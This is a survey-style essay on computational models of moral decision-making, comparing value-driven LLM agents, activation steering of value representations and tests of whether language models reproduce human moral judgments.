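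Luo and colleagues compared ValuePilot with 40 people, who rated the six values and then ranked actions in 11 scenarios. ValuePilot predicted people's first choice 46 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the best of several general language models given the same ratings. Without the ratings, ValuePilot's accuracy fell to 32 percent, which is good evidence that people's stated values help predict their choices. Adjusting for the situation added only 2.5 percentage points, less than the uncertainty in the full system's result. ValuePilot also doesn't plan, so it could rank returning the wallet above keeping it but couldn't work out what to do if the owner isn't home.

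### The Context-Value-Action architecture

People don't act on the same values at every moment. Someone who values self-direction may still go straight home to sleep after an exhausting day. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o did not reproduce this flexibility. When they told it to play a tired office worker with a score of 0.9 for self-direction and 0.6 for hedonism, it chose the gym 93 percent of the time.

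Their own system takes as input a person's recent history and a profile of ten values from Schwartz's theory. A language model trained on real behaviour proposes several actions. A separate verifier program scores how well each action fits the context and the values, and the system chooses the highest-scoring action. This resembles the two-stage process that Morris and colleagues found in people, although here the same value profile influences both stages.

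The data came from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and the location-sharing service Foursquare, and the researchers tested the system on users it had not seen in training. Adding the verifier raised accuracy from 43 to 47 percent for the ratings people gave businesses, and from 23 to 32 percent for their movements. Accuracy for the sentiment of conversations barely changed (52 and 53 percent). The spread of values across the system's simulated users was within about 1 percent of the real spread, whereas asking a language model to reason at length about a person's values reduced the spread by 41 percent.

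This is a much larger comparison with human behaviour than ValuePilot's, but it gives weak evidence that values caused the behaviour. An automated tool inferred each person's value profile from what they had written or done, so the profile may partly summarise their habits. Restaurant reviews and travel also involve few moral choices.

### ValuePlanner

Neither of those systems searches through sequences of actions. *ValuePlanner*, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, does this for a simulated household robot. The designer gives it a "persona", which is a list of weights on seven values. The value of a plan is

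ΔV = Σ w · ΔV_t

where ΔV_t lists how much step t adds to each value, w lists the weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 to stewardship and takes 1 from hedonism, while playing a game adds 4 to hedonism. With weights of 0.8 on stewardship and 0.2 on hedonism, cleaning is worth 3.8 and the game 0.8. With the weights reversed, cleaning is worth 0.2 and the game 3.2.

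A language model proposes a list of subgoals, such as a clean table or a full cup, and the list is then criticised using a second prompt for up to four rounds. A conventional planning program finds actions that achieve each subgoal, or shows that none exist. After each success, the language model reconsiders the remaining subgoals. This division is useful because language models can compare vague goals but sometimes propose physically impossible steps. Similar actions score lower each time, so that the robot doesn't keep cleaning the same table forever.

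ValuePlanner's plans scored 17.1 on average, compared with 11.9 for the best alternative, but another language model did the scoring. Two small studies collected human judgments. In one, 13 participants compared pairs of plans, and their preferences agreed well with the automatic scores. In the other, people watched 16 plans and guessed the robot's ranking of the seven values more accurately than chance. These studies show that people can recognise the values in the robot's behaviour, but not that people with those values would behave the same way.

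The choice of values also limits the moral considerations the system can account for. The researchers left out universalism, which includes concern for others, and merged benevolence and conformity into care for the home, because the robot lives alone. In the wallet case, those values would represent the owner's interests and the rule against theft.

### Language models as readers of scenarios

A language model can contribute to a model of moral choice without supplying values. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) and an earlier workshop paper with the same main title use a language model to extract morally relevant features from a description. A separate cognitive model then combines these features to predict people's judgments. In the wallet example, the features might include whether the owner is identifiable, what the finder intends, and how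 many people are likely to pass by.

This approach avoids several of the problems with sentence scores. For example, a language model could estimate how many people would leave a wallet on a busy street if they felt free to, and how many would on an empty one, and the universalization model could use both estimates. If the final prediction is wrong, a researcher can check whether the language model misread the scenario or the cognitive model combined the features badly.

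Researchers still have to decide which features matter, and *Morality is Contextual* (2025) presents a method for finding them. The method first groups scenarios by how people evaluated them. A language model then suggests short yes-or-no features that scenarios in one group share and others lack, and checks every scenario for each feature. Finally, the method learns a weight for each feature from the human data and predicts judgments of unseen scenarios, two at a time.

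Yes-or-no features lose information about amounts. "The wallet contains money" is true at both US$13.45 and US$94.15, but people returned the fuller wallets more often. Extracting features may also fail to prevent value entanglement. A language model asked whether someone intended harm might base its answer partly on how wrong the act seems. The cognitive model would then judge wrongness using a feature that already reflects it. Researchers would have to compare both the extracted features and the final judgments with people's answers.

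### Changing a value inside a language model

All of these systems attach values to choices from outside. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether values represented inside a language model affect its choices. It examined ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest, in six open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

For each value, a probe was trained to estimate from a model's activations how relevant a text is to that value, using a simple formula. The probes were trained on abstract descriptions, such as a sentence about how curiosity leads people to see the world, but they also responded to stories about events that matched the value and to the reasons models gave for concrete decisions. For example, the curiosity probe could detect a story about children deciphering an old diary.

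The researchers then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations:

x′ = x + α × k × w

Here x is the original activation, w is the direction, k adjusts its size, and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α made models more likely to label an event as relevant to the value and to choose the option that expressed it, such as a treasure hunt over a piano class. A negative α had the opposite effect. Steering did not change whether models labeled an abstract description as relevant.

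*BACH-V* suggests that abstract concepts serve as stable anchors, while their influence on particular decisions can vary. A simpler explanation is that the abstract questions were too easy. Models were already nearly certain about most of them, whereas the researchers had removed the events and choices on which models were most certain. If steering always lowered the log-odds of an answer by 2, an answer with a probability of 50 percent would fall to 12 percent, but one at 99 percent would fall only to 93 percent. Steering could therefore appear to affect decisions more than abstract answers even if it changed the log-odds equally.

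The study is still good evidence that these representations can affect decisions, at least close ones. But the probes measure how relevant a text is to a value, not how good an act is. Steering towards equality may make a model treat equality as the topic, which would also make it favour the equality option.

It is also unclear how specific such effects are to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all 14 models studied, copying the output of certain components from one version of a sentence to another changes the model's moral answers. The paper also examines whether the same components handle etiquette and prudence. If they do, changing them would alter a model's moral choices without isolating anything specific to morality.

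### Whether human values are made of language

According to one theory of human values, semantic representations are also central to motivation. Values, in this theory, are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn much as a language model does, by predicting what they hear and read, including a lot of talk about right and wrong. Rewards then tie the concepts to behaviour. A child praised for acts that adults call fair comes to find fairness itself attractive. The attraction spreads to associated concepts, so someone who approves of one policy and constantly hears it mentioned with another may come to approve of both, even if they are logically unrelated. When an urgent need such as hunger doesn't determine their actions, people plan by asking what they should do.

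The theory is speculative, but it would explain why people's values often conflict and can change after a conversation. It would also make an embedding a natural place to look for those values. However, the theory involves both prediction, which gives a concept its place among other concepts, and reward, which makes the concept motivating. A text embedding contains only the predictive component.

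Words themselves probably have no special role. People can value one meaning of a word and not another, and some people struggle to put their values into words. A defender of the theory can answer that "linguistic" refers to abstract concepts that language helps to shape. This reading is more plausible, but it makes text only indirect evidence of what people value.

In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes argues that motivation comes from valence, a number the brain assigns to each thought. If the thought of getting up has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it. Valence comes originally from innate drives, such as hunger, compassion and the wish to be liked, and learning spreads it to other thoughts.

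In Byrnes's model, the learned part of valence is roughly a weighted sum over the parts of a thought, similar to a projection. The weights depend on attention. A trip to the gym can appeal to someone who thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but not when they think of it as an hour in a loud, cold room. Similarly, someone who finds a wallet may return it if they picture the owner's relief but keep it if they picture the cash. A fixed score for "returning the wallet" can't represent this change. Innate drives can also override the sum, which is how Byrnes explains why people enjoy imagining an enemy's defeat even when every thought of the enemy is unpleasant.

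The two accounts agree that learned concepts can motivate people, but Byrnes gives a reason to distrust text as a record of what motivates them. Saying "I care about my friends" is itself an action, and people say it partly because of how it will sound, so someone can say it sincerely and still be a bad friend. If Byrnes is right, an embedding learned from text will overrepresent the values that people like to express. The argument relies on everyday examples, such as smokers who say they want to quit and then light a cigarette, rather than on experiments.

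### Knowing a value and acting on it

A person or a machine can represent a value without it affecting their choices. Someone who finds lost cash may understand exactly how much the owner will suffer and keep it anyway. In a model with weights, this person assigns the owner's loss the same score as a conscientious person would, but gives that score a weight of zero.

Fornari and colleagues' experiment on money and shocks provides some of the best evidence that, in people, learning which choices harm others is separate from caring about that harm. Participants who favoured money still learned something about which symbol hurt the other person. In the imaging group, one brain network tracked the shocks, and how much people cared had no detectable influence on that tracking.

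That experiment concerned pain, and knowing that an act is wrong might motivate people more directly. The evidence on this is mixed. In Maier and colleagues' work, participants changed their decisions more reliably than their ratings of moral rightness, but in Yu and colleagues' work, people who were more reluctant to shock others also gave pain more weight when they assigned blame. Recognising wrongness might have made them reluctant, or a general concern about harm might have produced both tendencies.

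Researchers can separate these explanations in a language model by steering it, because steering changes the representation directly. Nobody has changed a person's sense that an act is wrong as precisely, so for now a modeller has to estimate each person's weight on moral scores from their choices, as with κ. If "keeping the cash" is worth 4 before moral considerations and has a moral score of −3, a finder with a weight of 1 values keeping it at 4 − 3 = 1, while one with a weight of 0 values it at 4. Both may sincerely call it wrong.

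## How such models should be tested against people

A model can fit a person's choices well even if its moral scores are wrong or the person doesn't use anything like them. Tests range from comparing average ratings, which is easy to pass, to changing a single value and predicting what people will do next.

A model's purpose determines how demanding its test should be. A language model that stands in for human raters only has to give the answers they would give, while a model of moral cognition also has to reach those answers by the steps people use. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" among the mistakes people make about such stand-ins. The dispute over using language models in this way has produced much of the recent evidence on what each test can show.

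### Agreement with average ratings

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) showed 16 example scenarios to GPT-3.5 and then had it rate 464 others from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

A high correlation between a model's ratings and people's shows that the model's ratings are related to morality, but little else. Suppose half the scenarios describe good acts, which people rate 3 on average, and half describe bad acts, which they rate −3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A program that rates every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would give a rude remark the same rating as a murder, yet its ratings would have a correlation of 3 / √10 ≈ 0.95 with people's.

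Real data can have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reused 30 of the scenarios with a rating scale from −4 to 4. People's average ratings were at least 2.4 for the 16 good acts and at most −1.96 for the 14 bad ones. A program that gave one rating to every good act and another to every bad act would correlate 0.99 with those averages, the same as GPT-4o-mini. Separate correlations for good acts and bad acts would be more informative.

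Dillion and colleagues called their own result "just one anecdote" and noted exceptions to it. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

### The right order on the wrong scale

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. These invented ratings use the same scale from −4 to 4:

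| Act | People | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Holding a door open | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Going for a walk | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumping a queue | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Keeping the cash | −2 | −4 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.98, yet the model is wrong by 1.8 points on average, almost a quarter of the whole scale.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found errors of this kind in a 2025 study, which Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises. They compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. One model used only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used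 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values.

Some language models also exaggerate people's preferences when making choices. In the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare, people's preference for humans over animals has a strength of 0.6, equivalent to sparing the humans 80 percent of the time and the animals 20 percent. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports strengths above 0.9 for this preference in versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024.

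For a model of choice, exaggerating scores is a less serious fault than giving the same score to acts that people judge differently. Multiplying the model's scores in the table by 0.43 and subtracting 0.09 reduces the average error from 1.8 to 0.3, and researchers have to fit β and the weights to any new source of values anyway. But rescaling cannot separate two acts that have the same score. If a source gives −3 to both jumping a queue and stealing a bicycle, a planner will treat them as equally wrong.

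### Scores that track only what they should

A test of discriminant validity checks that a measure doesn't track something else. Cho and colleagues first confirmed that positions along their moral direction correlated with people's ratings of Dillion's 464 scenarios. They then projected onto the same direction animals that people had rated for size, US states rated for temperature and types of weather rated for wetness, and found no significant correlation with those ratings.

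Those controls are easy to pass, since nobody expects cold states to seem morally bad. Harder controls use attributes that often accompany moral value or share its vocabulary, such as pleasantness and good grammar. Value entanglement appeared only with these harder controls.

A model can also give the right verdict while getting other judgments wrong. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In earlier research, samples of 125 and 742 people had rated Bauer's character and possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher collected 1,600 sets of ratings from each of five language models, which they told to answer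 as people of various ages and genders.

Across the four versions, the models' average character ratings correlated between 0.90 and 0.95 with those of the smaller sample. A correlation based on four averages means little, however. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated Bauer's character almost the same for keeping quiet (4.09) as for telling the newspaper (4.08). The table shows how much ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

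| Raters | Good character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Wish to harm the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

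Both people and models rated Bauer more favorably for reporting the fraud. But people didn't take it as a sign of a greater wish to help, and they suspected somewhat more malice. Suspected malice also lowered people's ratings of Bauer's character, but this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

Rescaling can't correct these differences, because a change of zero stays zero on any scale. A model of moral judgment based on intentions would therefore get the wrong motives from such a source, and its verdicts could be wrong in stories where the motive matters more. The evidence comes from a single story, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analyses.

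### Small changes of wording

A model may do well on familiar scenarios because their wording resembles its training text. Schröder and colleagues therefore changed a word or two in each of their 30 scenarios to alter its meaning substantially. They had 374 American participants rate either the original scenarios or the reworded ones.

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
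| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

Rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's fell from 0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.53 on the reworded ones. The program with two answers would have a correlation of 0.52 if it ignored the rewording, so GPT-4o-mini did hardly better.

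The researchers also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Its correlation on the reworded scenarios was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the original Llama, so the extra training did not help here.

These models are now old, and some of the rewordings are strange, such as the one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. People may also have skimmed, since helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection got a favourable average rating, though the ratings varied widely. The test remains useful for newer models because a source of values can't pass it just by recognising familiar good and bad deeds.

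Plisiecki proposes a similar check for embeddings. It divides the similarity of two phrases that have the same meaning but different wording by the similarity of two phrases that look alike but differ in meaning. For example, if the cosine similarity is 0.85 for two differently worded descriptions of shaving an old man and 0.97 for the "shame him" and "shave him" sentences, the ratio is 0.88. A ratio below 1 suggests that the embedding responds more to wording than to meaning.

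The opposite fault is to reverse a verdict when nothing important has changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling a personal conflict in the third person reversed 27.3 percent of models' verdicts. Changing a trivial detail, such as adding that a conversation took place over breakfast, reversed 6.9 percent. People should rate both versions of each story too, since they may also judge someone more kindly when that person is the narrator.

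Even identical wording can give different results. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's share of utilitarian answers to the same trolley question fell from 30 to 14 percent between two tests nine days apart. A value component therefore needs a fixed copy of its language model, because a company can change what it serves under the same model name.

### Does context move people and models alike?

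Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested changes that should matter. They took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to do some good and, in separate versions, spelled out the benefits, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Almost all of the 22 language models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

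In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, willingness rose by 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for the benefits. In most models, the benefits had the largest effect. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether it responded to the changes as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the originals and OpenHermes, an older model, on 35 percent, yet OpenHermes better matched people's responses to family and vivid suffering.

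The human data limit how much this comparison can show. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people saw each version if the split was even. The standard error of the change in a single dilemma would then be about 12 points, as large as the average effect. Even a model that predicted people's true responses perfectly would correlate poorly with such noisy measurements.

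Language models have done better at predicting the results of whole experiments. According to QUT, an Australian university, a 2026 study in *Nature* found a strong correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. But Wu and Dreher cite research on 156 experiments in which models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Moral judgment involves many interactions, such as when pushing someone, which is wrong in most contexts, is right because a car is about to hit them.

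*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers commonly show that a model's answers are human-like in one setting, then use the model in place of people in a related one. The results on rewording and context are a reason to collect some human data in each new setting.

### Beating the alternatives

A model may predict new cases well for reasons unrelated to its theory. It supports the theory only if it predicts better than rivals that lack the feature in question. The program with two answers is one such rival, and many published correlations would look less impressive compared with that program's. The test must also include cases where the models make different predictions, such as the choices people made after the money or the shocks stopped in Fornari and colleagues' study.

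Researchers first have to check that their experiment can measure the model's parameters. In parameter recovery, they simulate choices by an artificial person whose parameters they know, fit the model to those choices, and see whether they get the same parameters back. With the harm-aversion model, this can fail if every offer is £5 for one extra shock. At β = 1, a person with κ = 0.2 accepts 98 percent of the time and a person with κ = 0.4 accepts 93 percent. Over 20 choices, they differ by about one acceptance, which could easily be chance. If the offer is £5 for ten extra shocks, the same two people accept 88 and 27 percent of the time, and 20 choices are enough to tell them apart.

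The same method works for whole models. Researchers simulate data from each candidate model in turn and check whether their comparison selects the model that produced the data. If it often selects the wrong one, its selection on real data is only weak evidence for that model.

When one option is far better than another, people choose it almost every time, so their choices hardly reveal how much better it is. Response times can reveal more. In the simple drift-diffusion model with b = 1, doubling the drift from 2 to 4 raises the share of better choices only from 98 to nearly 100 percent, but it roughly halves the average response time, from 0.48 to 0.25 units. A source of values that gets the size of such differences wrong could therefore predict choices well and response times badly. Researchers have already tested Psychological Value Theory on response times.

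### Who should get the kidney?

Two people can make the same choice by different methods. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Ten applied thresholds or other nonlinear rules to the patients' features, such as caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some participants ignored most features to make the decision easier, and some awarded points to each patient.

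Researchers often model such choices by giving each feature a weight and adding up the results. Suppose patient A has one dependent, would gain ten years of life and has waited two years, while patient B has four dependents, would gain eight years and has waited one. With a weight of 1 per dependent and 0.5 per year gained or waited, A scores 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 and B scores 4 + 4 + 0.5 = 8.5, so B gets the kidney. Someone who considers whether each patient has dependents, but not how many, sees a tie on that feature. If they then choose the patient who is ahead on more features, they pick A, who would gain more years and has waited longer.

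*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes models that can represent such methods. The models first apply an "editing rule" to each feature, which may apply a threshold, shrink large differences or ignore the feature. They then compare the edited features, either by counting as above or by adding up scores and turning the difference into a probability. The models learn each person's editing rules from that person's choices.

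Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from axioms. Under one axiom, the order of presentation shouldn't matter, so if a person picks A over B 80 percent of the time, they pick B over A 20 percent of the time. Under another, the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C. With the softmax rule, for example, odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1, so the person picks A over C 86 percent of the time. People may violate either axiom, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms partly describe how people should choose, so researchers building a descriptive model have to treat them as hypotheses to test.

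On kidney decisions, the new models were at least as accurate as earlier ones, and a person can read and check the rules they learn. But similar accuracy is weak evidence that people use those rules. The interviews suggest that they do, although people can misdescribe their own reasoning. A stronger test would use pairs like the one above, where adding and counting lead to different choices.

### People who change their answers

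Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed doubt about their judgments. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people gave different answers to the same scenario at different times.

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Suppose a person gives their usual answer 90 percent of the time and the opposite answer 10 percent of the time. Two of their answers to the same question will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Even a model that always predicts the usual answer will match only 90 percent of single answers, so 85 percent would be an excellent result. Unless a study repeats questions, researchers can't tell whether a model's errors come from the model or from people's inconsistency.

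Asking people the same moral question at least three times would help to distinguish a change of mind from inconsistency. Someone who has learned something keeps giving the new answer, while an inconsistent person goes back and forth. A model of moral learning should predict the lasting changes.

Averages also hide disagreement between people. If half the participants rate an act 4 and half rate it −4, a model that rates it 0 matches the average but no participant's rating. Dillion and colleagues warned that a language model can act only as a single participant, and instructing models to imitate different people has not solved this. In Wu and Dreher's data, an age difference of almost 16 years changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. Researchers can test a model of individuals by estimating a person's weights from some choices and checking whether those weights predict the person's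 other choices better than the group's average weights do.

### Few cultures and imaginary cases

Most of the human data here come from a narrow range of people. Schröder's raters and Keswani's interviewees lived in the United States, and Cho's raters were native English speakers. Dillion and colleagues expected language models to be most accurate for Western English speakers and noted that models can't represent cultures absent from their training text, such as that of the Hadza in Tanzania. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports research in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western cultures. A model that agrees with American raters may therefore disagree with people elsewhere, and comparing it with other models won't reveal the problem if they share the same bias.

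People from different cultures might value outcomes differently, or they might differ in how they use those values to choose. The Chinese students' strong bias towards doing nothing in the tests of Psychological Value Theory may reflect a difference in how they choose. A test should therefore collect value ratings as well as choices in each culture.

Hypothetical questions are a separate problem because people's answers may not match what they do. Americans' guesses about the lost wallets, for example, were the reverse of what happened, so a stand-in that reproduced those guesses perfectly would be a bad model of actual behavior.

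### Changing one thing at a time

In all the tests so far, a score might predict people's judgments only because it correlates with whatever influences them. Researchers can rule this out by changing one factor, keeping the rest constant and checking whether judgments change as the model predicts.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) applies this method to the story of Dr Bauer. One version adds a sentence stating a motive, such as wanting to harm the colleague. Another adds that Bauer acted without wanting to harm the colleague. A third adds only that it happened on a Tuesday afternoon. The Tuesday version is a control, because any extra sentence might change the ratings. The denial helps to show whether a model responds to the stated motive or just to the mention of harm.

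Researchers can also intervene inside a language model. Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction, and Sauter and Schirmer used a similar method to make models more or less sensitive to context. These interventions show what drives a model's answers, but they are evidence about people only if changing the corresponding factor in a story has the same effect on people.

### A test program for a value component

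Suppose a planner gets a moral score and a hedonic score for every act and outcome from an embedding. The following program would test whether those scores help to explain human choices:

1. Collect separate ratings. Researchers write about a hundred descriptions in which wrongness and pleasantness vary independently, including kind acts that are unpleasant and lucky events that involve no virtue. Different groups rate how wrong each act is, how pleasant it is for the person acting, and how pleasant it is for anyone else affected. Some raters answer again two weeks later, and again after that, to measure how consistent they are.
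2. Choose the rival sources in advance. The embedding competes with the human ratings themselves, a language model that rates each description directly, a program that answers only "good" or "bad", and a source with hedonic scores alone. All of them use the same planner, so that a difference in results comes from the values.
3. Predict choices with several steps. Participants face problems like the lost wallet, with stated probabilities and a second decision if the first attempt fails. Researchers check parameter recovery on simulated choices, fit β and the weights to some of the problems, and predict choices and response times on the rest. The new problems include rewordings that change the meaning and others that don't.
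4. Change one value alone. In one version of the wallet problem, the owner is so rich that the loss won't be felt. A new group of raters confirms that this reduces the owner's pain and leaves the finder's gain and the wrongness of taking the money about the same.

The fourth step can separate two sources, as an example shows. Suppose the cash is worth 4 to the finder, the act of taking it −1 and the owner's loss −2, so keeping it is worth 1. Returning it is worth 2. At β = 1, the finder keeps the cash 27 percent of the time. If the rich owner feels no loss, keeping it is worth 3 and the share rises to 73 percent. A source that combines the act and the loss in a fixed score of −3 predicts 27 percent in both versions.

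The embedding would fail as a source of graded values if the program with two answers predicted the choices as well as the embedding did. If the human ratings predicted the choices well and the embedding did not, the embedding's scores would be at fault. If the human ratings also predicted the choices poorly, the problem would more likely be the planner or the idea of combining such values.

Researchers should run the program in at least two languages, with descriptions written by people from each culture rather than translated from English. Some choices should also have real consequences. As in the shock experiments, researchers could carry out one of each participant's decisions, with real money going to the participant or a stranger.
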